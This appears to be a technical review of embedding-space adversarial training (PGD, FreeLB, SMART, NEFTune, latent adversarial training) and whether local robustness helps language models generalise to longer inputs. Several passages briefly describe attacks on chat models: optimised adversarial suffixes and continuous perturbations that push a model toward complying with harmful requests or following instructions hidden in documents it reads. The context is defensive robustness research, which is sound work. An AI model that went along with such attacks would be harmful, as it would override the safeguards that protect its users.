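# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent in embedding space, and whether local robustness improves generalisation to longer inputs

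## Token embeddings, local robustness and longer inputs

Embedding-space adversarial training trains a language model to keep giving correct answers despite small distortions in the numbers that represent its input text. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a token embedding. During training, an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the small shift in these numbers that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the shifted input. Researchers first used such shifts to make text classifiers more accurate, and later to make chat models harder to manipulate. It is less clear whether the resulting stability also helps with inputs that differ from the training data in larger ways, particularly longer inputs.

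### From text to attention weights

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of fixed size, such as 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. A text of n tokens becomes n vectors e₁, …, eₙ, and the rest of the network receives only these vectors.

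The lookup gives "dog" the same vector wherever it appears in the sentence, so information about order has to come from elsewhere. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) review the usual designs in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. Absolute position encoding adds a vector pᵢ for position i, so the first layer receives eᵢ + pᵢ. Relative encodings leave the embeddings unchanged and use the distance between two tokens at the attention step. Rotary encoding also acts at this step, rotating vectors by an angle that depends on position. Some models have no explicit encoding and get information about order from the restriction that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

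Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, usually scaled by a constant and with any position term added, is the attention logit ℓᵢⱼ, a raw score for how much token i draws on token j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

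aᵢⱼ = exp(ℓᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓᵢₖ)

Token i then receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. After many such layers, the model produces one logit per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

The formula does not fix n. As Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, a single setting of the weights defines a function on sequences of any length, position encodings aside. But the sum in the denominator gains terms as the input grows, so a longer input can dilute attention even when the original tokens' embeddings are unchanged. For example, if one relevant token has a logit 5 higher than every other token, it gets a weight of 0.88 among 20 other tokens and 0.13 among 1,000.

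### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced them for image classifiers by searching for the barely visible change that maximised the network's error. The same change could make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify the image.

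*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the standard illustration. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Their explanation uses a linear score w·x with n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m. The worst shift moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of coordinates even when ε is fixed.

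Text comes in discrete units, so a word cannot be changed by one per cent the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker who has to produce real text must search among swaps of characters, words or sentences, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this discrete search a central difficulty. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) avoided the search by shifting the word embeddings, where gradients are available. They acknowledged that the shifted vector matches no word and that an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they proposed the method only to stabilise a classifier, not as a defence.

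An embedding-space attack shifts the vectors continuously, while a token-space attack changes the text itself. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch between the two the embedding gap. Every point in image space is a valid image, but usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors near an embedded sentence map back to any sentence. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) also notes that "good" and "bad" often have neighbouring embeddings, so a large perturbation budget may include a word that changes the right answer.

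### What local robustness means

Write x for the embeddings of an input, y for its correct answer and f for the model. The model is locally robust at x, with perturbation budget ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every shift δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*When to Trust AI* (2023) likewise defines the property for an input x with a known label y. It defines the "maximal safe radius" as the distance from x to the nearest point where the decision changes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the answer stay the same, f(x + δ) = f(x). A model that gives the same answer to every input satisfies this definition, which is a good reason to include y when the question is about competence.

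The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the shift. Miyato and colleagues cap the Euclidean norm of the shift over the whole text. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trains GPT-2 Small with a separate cap for each token, at 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding norm. The same per-token cap ε allows a larger total shift on a longer input. A text of n tokens can move by up to √n·ε, which is 10ε for 100 tokens and 20ε for 400.

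Robustness at one input says little about a model, so researchers average. Casadio and colleagues count the share of neighbourhoods, drawn around the inputs in a dataset, on which a verification program can prove that the class never changes. For training, the usual quantity is the average worst-case loss, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give in *Adversarial Training* as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

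where L is the loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights to bring this average down, and PGD approximates the maximum inside it. Note what the average runs over: inputs from the training distribution. If that distribution stops at 40-digit numbers, the average has no term for 41.

### Length generalisation

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a small transformer on additions of up to 40 digits, and their best run got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit additions right. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, use a stricter definition for their theorems, which requires a model trained on sequences up to length T to make zero error at every length. Experimenters instead measure accuracy at some chosen lengths,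 and even there high accuracy can be hard to achieve. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes plain transformers as struggling with longer binary additions unless the data contain explicit markers for matching digits.

Generalising to longer inputs is one kind of out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing correctly on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Ahuja and Mansouri consider it alongside compositional generalisation, where the test sequences are no longer than those in training but combine familiar tokens in unfamiliar ways. In both cases, the test includes inputs that had zero probability under the training distribution. *Tropical Attention* (2025) adds value generalisation, where the test numbers are larger than any in training, and counts resistance to adversarial attack as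 another kind of out-of-distribution generalisation.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues study generalisation to other lengths because it indicates whether a model has learned the right algorithm. In their counting task, a model given 2 and 5 must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The rule "add one to the last number until you reach the end point" works at any length. But models trained only on sequences of the same length did not generalise to other lengths at all, which the researchers attribute to shortcut programs that fit the training data.

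### One cause or two

A model that has learned the rule of a task, rather than surface cues that happen to accompany the right answer, should be stable under small shifts in the token embeddings and also correct on longer inputs. The hypothesis is that training for this stability might also improve generalisation to longer inputs.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described image classifiers as a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars always appeared in two of the corners and moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. They think adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence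 of such shortcuts, and they treat an adversarial attack as a test on worst-case out-of-distribution data. If they are right, models could fail under attack and on longer inputs for the same reason.

Adversarial training could improve generalisation to longer inputs by changing which features a model relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature of the input useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to the input. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, but adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust ones, because an adversary can reverse their correlation with the label and so raise the training loss.

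Elimadi's experiment on GPT-2 Small partly fits this picture. On a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model were over 99 per cent accurate, but the adversarially trained model had 1,196 active internal features at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary one. On a second task with a very simple rule, completing a span of years with a later year, the adversarially trained model did worse, scoring 0.44 against the ordinary model's 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1.

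The chain of reasoning has deeper problems. Ilyas and colleagues themselves showed that non-robust features are real regularities. A classifier trained on images in which only these features predicted the label still did well on the ordinary test set, so dropping them is not the same as dropping mistakes. Some adversarial examples also don't depend on non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at close to the smallest possible distance. Learned shortcuts can't explain these examples, because the networks haven't been trained.

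A shortcut can be perfectly robust, as the sources' own examples suggest. I think this is the decisive gap in the argument that local robustness improves generalisation to longer inputs.

 

Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow is on a beach. Small changes to pixel values can't remove the grass, so adversarial training does little to stop such a classifier from relying on it. Similarly, an arithmetic model that finds the digits to add by their absolute position may be unaffected by small shifts in the digit embeddings but still select the wrong digits when the numbers get longer.

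The rival view is that local robustness and length generalisation are separate properties, because adding a small shift δ to an input x of n vectors always gives another input of n vectors. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also define a discrete version of local robustness, which counts only the points in the neighbourhood that are real text, but it too covers only texts with the same number of positions. *Tropical Attention* similarly describes length, value and adversarial tests as stressing "complementary facets" of competence.

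A model can be locally robust without generalising to longer inputs, and vice versa, as two hypothetical models show. The first replaces every incoming vector with the nearest token embedding, then looks up the answer in a table of all additions up to 40 digits. It withstands any shift of a token smaller than half the distance between the two closest embeddings, but it cannot add 41-digit numbers. The second carries out school addition at any length when it receives exact token embeddings, and outputs nonsense for any other vector. It is correct on every text input but has no local robustness. So the hypothesis that local robustness improves generalisation to longer inputs cannot hold for all possible models. It could still hold for the models that training tends to produce, but the definitions alone give no reason to believe that it does.

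### Three meanings of "longer"

Much confusion comes from the word "longer", which can refer to the task, the attack or the output.

In this hypothesis, a longer input means a bigger problem of the same kind, such as adding 100-digit numbers after training on 40-digit numbers. The correct answer changes with the input, and reaching it takes more steps.

Resisting longer adversarial suffixes is weak evidence that a model will handle longer tasks. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request and optimises until a chat model complies. Researchers can train a model against short suffixes and test it against long ones, but the right response to a harmful request is a refusal at any suffix length. A model could therefore score perfectly on this test by refusing every request, which wouldn't work for a task like addition, where the right answer depends on the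 input.

Longer outputs are a third issue. In the counting task of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, the request always consists of two numbers, and "length" means the number of tokens the model writes. The context still grows, because a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, and an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. In addition problems, more digits make both the question and the answer longer. If a model gets a 100-digit problem wrong, the wrong total alone doesn't show whether it failed to handle the longer question or the longer answer.

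## How the training procedure works

### The min-max objective

The average worst-case loss becomes a training objective once the model's weights, written θ, are free to change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximisation over δ is the inner problem, and the minimisation over θ is the outer problem. In the original experiments, x was an image. For a language model, x is the matrix of token embeddings, and the formula stays the same.

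No known method solves either problem exactly for a large neural network. The loss usually has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search that follows the gradient may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that lay far apart but had very similar losses. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller check in embedding space and found that searches from 100 random starts reached almost the same loss for the language model RoBERTa. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value is evidence of local robustness but doesn't prove it.

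The outer problem needs the gradient of a maximum, and the worst δ depends on θ. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximiser, one can compute this gradient by holding δ fixed and differentiating the loss with respect to θ alone. Neither condition held for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which had activation functions with kinks and only approximate maximisers, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Network size mattered more, since very small networks ended up predicting the same class for every image under adversarial training, although ordinary training on them worked.

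### The loop, line by line

For one batch of training texts, PGD over embeddings runs as follows.

1. Look up the token embeddings x, and set δ to a small random matrix of the same shape.
2. Run the model on x + δ and backpropagate to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The weights don't change here.
3. Divide g by its norm, so that only its direction matters.
4. Take a step uphill, δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖, where α is the step size.
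5. Project back inside the budget. If ‖δ‖ is larger than ε, replace δ with ε·δ/‖δ‖.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until there have been K steps.
7. Run the model on x + δ once more, now treating δ as a constant, and use the gradient with respect to θ to update the weights.

The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the goal is usually to minimise a function. Here the loop minimises the negative of the loss, so it increases the loss. Line 3 matters because gradients differ greatly in length between examples. When the model is already nearly certain of the right answer, g is close to zero, and a step proportional to g would be tiny.

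Each of the K steps takes one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, and the weight update takes another pair. Ordinary training needs only one pair per update, so PGD training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. Many recipes also include some ordinary training. Elimadi minimised (1 − a)·L_clean + a·L_adv, with a set to 0.2 or 0.5 and ten PGD steps, which requires twelve pairs of passes per batch.

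This still takes much less compute than searching over real text. *SecPO* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in the documents a model reads, describes the discrete search method GCG as too computationally demanding to run inside the training loop and instead tests a continuous search of five or ten steps. With larger models, researchers also reduce the computing resources needed for the outer problem. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) leaves the original weights unchanged, trains small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), and stores the model at 4-bit precision.

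### A worked example

Suppose a text has two tokens with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A classifier averages them to (0.5, 0.5) and takes the dot product with the weights w = (2, 1), which gives a score of 1.5. A positive score means the classifier predicts the correct class.

The loss rises as the score falls, so moving each token in the direction −w raises the loss fastest. The length of w is √5, or about 2.24, so moving both tokens a distance r in this direction lowers the score by about 2.24r. With a budget of 0.7 per token, a step size of 0.3, and δ starting at zero, the first step brings the score to 0.83 and the second to 0.16. The third step would move each token to a distance of 0.9, but the projection pulls it back to 0.7, where the score is about −0.07 and the classifier is wrong. With a budget of 0.5 per token, the lowest possible score is 0.38, so the classifier is still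 correct.

A budget of 0.7 for the whole sequence is much tighter. The most damaging perturbation moves each token by 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, and leaves a score of 0.39. Moving only one token by the full 0.7 would leave a score of 0.72.

With the usual logistic loss and fixed embeddings, the weight update moves w in the direction of the average shifted embedding, which is (−0.13, 0.19) after the 0.7 per-token attack. The first weight therefore falls and the second rises, whereas ordinary training on the clean text would raise both equally. This change is useful because it moves the weights closer to equal. A classifier with weights (1.5, 1.5) has the same clean score of 1.5, but its weight vector is shorter (2.12), so under the same attack it keeps a score of about 0.015, which is barely high enough to classify the text correctly.

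Because this classifier is linear, a single step of length 0.7 would have produced the same shift. In a transformer, the gradient changes as δ changes, so the procedure takes several smaller steps.

### Choosing the budget

Published limits on perturbation size differ by orders of magnitude. At the low extreme, *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) lets each coordinate of an embedding move by at most 0.00001.

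| Work | What the budget limits | ε | Steps K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | Euclidean norm, whole text | about 5, on normalised embeddings | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Euclidean norm, whole text | 0.15 to 0.6 | 2 or 3 |
| Elimadi | Euclidean norm, each token | 5 to 10% of the mean embedding norm | 10 |
| Jiang and colleagues | each coordinate | 0.00001 | 1 |

These values of ε are not directly comparable because they use different norms. The Euclidean norm treats all directions alike, and projection shrinks the whole shift. The maximum norm (L∞) limits each coordinate separately, so the steepest step follows the sign of the gradient in every coordinate, and projection clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. In the two-token example, an L∞ budget of 0.5 reduces the score to 0, while the Euclidean budget of 0.5 per token left it at 0.38. The gap grows with dimension.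 For embeddings of 768 numbers, an L∞ budget of ε allows a shift with a Euclidean length of up to 27.7ε. *RobustSentEmbed* (2024) compares the L1, L2 and L∞ norms for training sentence embeddings and adopts L∞, which gave the best results on tests of sentence similarity.

The budget can limit the shift of each token separately or of the text as a whole. Under a whole-text budget, the search moves the tokens that most affect the output furthest. If the classifier in the example weighted its tokens 0.9 and 0.1 instead of equally, the worst shift would move the first token nine times as far as the second. A per-token budget lets every token move the full distance. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) defines the usual method for chat models with a per-token budget, though its search raises the probability of a harmful reply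 instead of the loss on a correct one.

Some methods compromise between the two. In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) scale each token's shift by its size relative to the largest shift in the text, so that tokens with large gradients can shift further, and then cap the total shift. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts ε to the number of coordinates in the input, because its sentences vary in length.

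### How far ε reaches

A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports these distances for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. In the L∞ norm, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart. The budget in that work is 0.001, one thirtieth of the smallest distance. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested random noise at the strengths that researchers use for training. They added it to 5,200 training texts and rounded every vector to the nearest token embedding, and no token changed.

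When the perturbation budget ε is small, embedding-space training never shows the model a different word. Real attacks on text do change words, and *SemRoDe* (2024) points out that a word substitution often moves the embedding further than ε. If the training helps against such attacks, the stability it produces must extend beyond the region searched during training.

A small perturbation budget can still be damaging. In the two-token example, the embeddings are √2 (about 1.41) apart, so a shift of 0.7 leaves each vector closer to its own token than to the other, but it flips the answer.

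A large perturbation budget ε can make the training label wrong. For example, "good" and "bad" have neighbouring embeddings, so a perturbation could turn one into the other while the label stays the same. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the extreme case, in which ε is large enough to turn any image into any other.

### Steps, starting points and targets

Taking more steps finds more damaging shifts, up to a point. In *RobustSentEmbed*, results improved gradually from 1 to 12 steps and hardly at all beyond that, but the final method uses 5 to save time. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8, and 40 steps of size 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. Both sets of steps add up to more than ε, so the search can get from the centre to the edge of the budget. Zhu and colleagues sometimes used steps that add up to less than ε and relied on the random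 start to cover the remaining distance.

In image models, single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the single-step attack keeps rising (*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, 2022). Mądry and colleagues attribute a similar failure to the narrow range of examples that a single step produces, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to other perturbations. Larger steps make the collapse more likely. Adding noise to the attack helps without extra computation, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even this fails at larger budgets. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear within the budget, and one step does nearly as well as many.

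Two or three steps can also be too few for plain PGD on text. Zhu and colleagues measured the robustness of fine-tuned RoBERTa models with a much stronger search of 2,000 steps. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median worst-case increase in loss was about twenty times larger after three-step PGD training than after ordinary fine-tuning. PGD training reduced this increase on the other two tasks they examined. One bad result out of three is thin evidence, but anyone studying the effects of local robustness should first check that the training produced it.

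Starting the search from a fresh random δ gives the model different shifts each time it sees the same text, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch. Other methods start from a more informative shift. Zhao and colleagues list methods that reuse the shift from the previous batch or the previous pass through the data. Li and Qiu keep a table with one stored shift for every token in the vocabulary, so when "dog" appears in another sentence, the search starts from the shift found for "dog" last time.

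Finally, the procedure must specify which vectors to shift. Zhu and colleagues shift only the word embeddings, not the position vectors. Elimadi also applies the shift before GPT-2 adds its position vectors, and leaves the special token unchanged. In a model that adds position vectors, the distinction is partly a matter of naming, because the sum eᵢ + δᵢ + pᵢ is the same whether the shift is applied to the word embedding or to the position vector. In a model with rotary or relative encoding, shifting the embeddings cannot change the distances between tokens. Adversarial training therefore never exposes such a model to changed position information, which is one of the things that changes when an input gets longer.

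The task can also restrict which embeddings to shift. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, trained models that read computer programs. Shifting a keyword's embedding might amount to changing the program, so they shift only the embeddings of variable, function and class names. They also apply the same shift to every occurrence of a name, since a variable must keep one name throughout.

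### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

If ε is fixed and the embeddings are free to grow, training can lower the adversarial loss without making the model more robust in a useful sense. In the two-token example, if we multiply both embeddings by ten and divide w by ten, the clean score is still 1.5. But w now has length 0.22, so the attack with a budget of 0.7 per token lowers the score by only 0.16, to 1.34. The classifier still computes the same function of the text, so a change of words would fool it just as easily as before.

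Miyato and colleagues identified this escape and blocked it by normalising the embeddings. They replace each word's vector vₖ with

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

where the mean E(v) and the variance Var(v) weight each word by its frequency in the training data. Enlarging all the vectors then has no effect, because the division undoes it. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* repeats the normalisation every time the embeddings enter the network, and normalises the ordinary model as well to keep the comparison fair.

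Scaling the budget ε with the size of the embeddings also works. Elimadi sets ε as a percentage of the mean embedding norm, recomputed for each mini-batch. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed ε without normalisation. They were fine-tuning models after long pretraining, so the embeddings probably had little time to grow, but nothing in the objective prevents them from growing.

Pushing embeddings apart can also be a real improvement, if it increases the gaps between words relative to the size of their vectors. In *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Gong and Liu (2019) shifted the output embeddings. A language model compares these vectors with its context vector h to score each possible next word. The worst shift has an exact formula, −ε·h/‖h‖, so the method needs no search and adds almost no computation. They proved that if a word still scores highest in some context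 under this attack, its vector must be more than ε away from every other word's. Otherwise the attack could move it onto another word's vector, and it would no longer score highest. They set ε in proportion to each vector's length, so lengthening all the vectors by the same factor gives no advantage.

### One step, with and without labels

Miyato and colleagues used the simplest version of the search. They treated the log-probability of the correct label as linear near the input and took one step of full length, r = −ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of that log-probability. They then added the loss at the shifted embeddings to the ordinary loss.

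Their second method, virtual adversarial training, searches for the shift that most changes the model's output probabilities, measuring the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This requires no correct label, so the model can also train on unlabelled text. However, it trains only the weaker form of local robustness, in which the answer has to stay the same but need not be right. The model has to learn correct answers from the ordinary loss on the labelled texts.

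The method needs a random start because the gradient vanishes at δ = 0, where the two outputs are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. It therefore adds a tiny random vector first, takes the gradient there, and rescales that gradient to length ε. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reports that approximating the gradient of this loss takes no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes.

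### FreeLB: using every step

Plain PGD uses its K search steps only to find δ, then runs one more forward and backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. At every step, FreeLB adds 1/K of the current weight gradient to a running total, then moves δ as usual. After K steps it updates the weights once with the total. This takes K forward-backward passes instead of K + 1.

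An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step. Zhu and colleagues object that each shift is then out of date, because it was chosen to raise the loss most for the weights before the update. They found a similar problem with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If different parts are switched off at each step, each step attacks a slightly different network, so they keep the same parts off for all K steps.

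FreeLB trains on the shifts from the random start through the second-to-last one. The final shift, usually the most damaging, never contributes to the weight update. Zhu and colleagues chose K = 2 for four of their eight main tasks. At that setting, half of the weight gradient comes from the random start and half from the shift one step later, so FreeLB is partly training on noise.

### SMART: penalising changes in the output

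SMART keeps the ordinary loss on the clean text and adds a penalty:

L(f(x), y) + λ · max D(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For classification, D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and the penalty's weight λ is 1, 3 or 5. As in virtual adversarial training, the penalty needs no label. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and the penalty reduces that factor near the training texts.

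The search takes one step from a random start. The step size is 0.001, a hundred times the budget, so the projection moves any coordinate whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest one back to the edge of the budget. The result is close to a pure sign step.

SMART has a second, non-adversarial component, which penalises the model at each update if its outputs on the clean texts move too far from those produced by a running average of its earlier weights. This keeps fine-tuning from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining. Comparing SMART with ordinary fine-tuning therefore tests the two components together.

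### Random noise instead of an attack

NEFTune, from Jain and colleagues, replaces the search with random noise. For a text of n tokens with d numbers per embedding, it draws every entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies the result by α/√(nd), where α is now the strength of the noise. The Euclidean norm of the scaled noise over the whole text is then about α/√3 regardless of the text's length, which is 2.9 for α = 5 and 8.7 for α = 15. Training takes as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

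Training with random noise lowers the average loss around an input, while adversarial training targets the worst-case loss. These differ greatly in high dimensions because, as Miyato and colleagues stress, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For 100 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings, only about 0.4 per cent of a typical random shift's length lies along the gradient, compared with all of it for a single-step attack.

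Random noise can also improve accuracy, so a gain after adversarial training is weak evidence that worst-case robustness caused it, unless the experiment includes a control with random noise. In the experiments of Miyato and colleagues, every adversarial method beat every noise method, as one would expect, but later results are less clear. In a bug-detection test by Li and colleagues, random shifts alone produced between about half and nine-tenths of the accuracy gain from adversarial shifts, depending on the model and the method. Jain and colleagues found that noise improved a chat model's answers more than FreeLB did, with ChatGPT as the judge.

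### Shifting hidden layers, or adding positions

The same training loop can perturb the vectors in later layers of a transformer instead of the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the embeddings as the first hidden layer and uses embedding-space training as the baseline for attacks deeper in the network. To attack a deeper layer, the procedure splits the model into a lower part that turns text into hidden vectors h and an upper part that turns h into an answer, then searches for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most when added to h. If only one layer is attacked, each search step needs to run only the upper part, so it takes less compute.

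*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies PGD to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The attack perturbs only the token positions in the user's prompt. Perturbing several layers at once, each with its own ε, usually worked better than perturbing one. Because attention mixes information from other tokens into each hidden vector, ε at this level does not correspond simply to a distance between words.

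One variant in *SecPO* leaves the existing embeddings unchanged and inserts ten extra vectors into the input, which start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". An optimiser then adjusts these vectors to make the model more likely to follow an instruction hidden in the text. The attack is limited only by its number of steps, five or ten, and does not project the vectors back to a small region around their starting points. Of these variants, only this one has an attack that makes the input longer, and it always adds the same ten positions.

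## Results on language classification benchmarks

A text classifier assigns a passage a label, such as "positive review" or "sports news". Most experiments that train classifiers with adversarial perturbations in embedding space date from 2019 to 2022 and use BERT or RoBERTa, encoder models that process a whole text at once. Accuracy on unaltered text usually rose slightly. Accuracy under word-substitution attacks rose a lot in some studies and hardly at all in others. Training settings that improved one kind of accuracy often did little for the other.

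### The first gains in accuracy

Adversarial training tends to lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, two standard image collections. On GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks, however, they found that FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of ensembles of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, FreeLB beat their own rerun of RoBERTa by 1.25 points on the development set, but on the test set it beat the published model by only 0.1, scoring 72.2 against 72.1.

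SMART's gains were larger and depended heavily on the amount of training data. With BERT-base, Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.5 to 71.2 on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,500 training examples. Accuracy rose from 84.5 to 85.6 on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, and from 92.9 to 93.0 on SST-2, a film-review task with 67,000 examples.

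*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) moved the perturbation into pretraining, where BERT learns to fill in hidden words. Its method, ALUM, uses a penalty like SMART's, with the same tiny perturbation budget and a single search step. Each adversarial training step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so the researchers also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps instead of 1 million to match the training time. On MNLI, the ordinary model scored 84.5, the longer-trained one 85.0 and ALUM 85.8, so extra training time alone could explain about two-fifths of the gain. On ANLI, a harder inference test designed to fool language models, the scores were 47.4, 47.8 and 50.1, so extra training time could explain much less of the gain.

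### Shifting embeddings or swapping words

These studies measured accuracy on fixed test sets. A word-substitution attack instead changes words in each text until the model under attack misclassifies it. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained eight versions of BERT to classify film reviews and ran four such attacks on each.

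One version was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Two were also trained on extra texts prepared in advance, one by masking words and having a model refill them (SSMBA), the other by translating the text into another language and back. Three were trained on texts in which an attack algorithm swapped words during training. The last two were trained with shifted embeddings, using three PGD steps and limiting the shift to a Euclidean norm of 0.003. Of these, PGD-AT trains on the correct label, while LDS penalises changes in the output, much as SMART does.

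The table gives clean accuracy on IMDB and on MR, which has shorter texts, and the attack success rate averaged over the four attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Training | IMDB accuracy | MR accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 85.27 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Refilled words (SSMBA) | 93.49 | 85.24 | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 84.96 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
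| Word swaps (A2T) | 92.59 | 83.58 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Word swaps (A2T with a masked language model) | 92.70 | 83.90 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| Word swaps (BERT-Attack) | 92.63 | 84.61 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Embeddings (LDS) | 93.24 | 86.49 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| Embeddings (PGD-AT) | 93.80 | 86.59 | 66.2 | 60.5 |

PGD-AT had the best clean accuracy on both datasets and on reviews from a different website. Training on word swaps reduced clean accuracy every time. Altinisik and colleagues think this is because a swap can change a text's meaning while the training label stays the same.

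Their conclusion that perturbing the text gives the most robustness needs some qualification. Word-swap training produced more robust models than embedding-space training on both datasets, but back-translation, which involves no adversary, was the most robust on IMDB by a wide margin. PGD-AT was slightly easier to attack than ordinary BERT on IMDB and slightly harder on MR.

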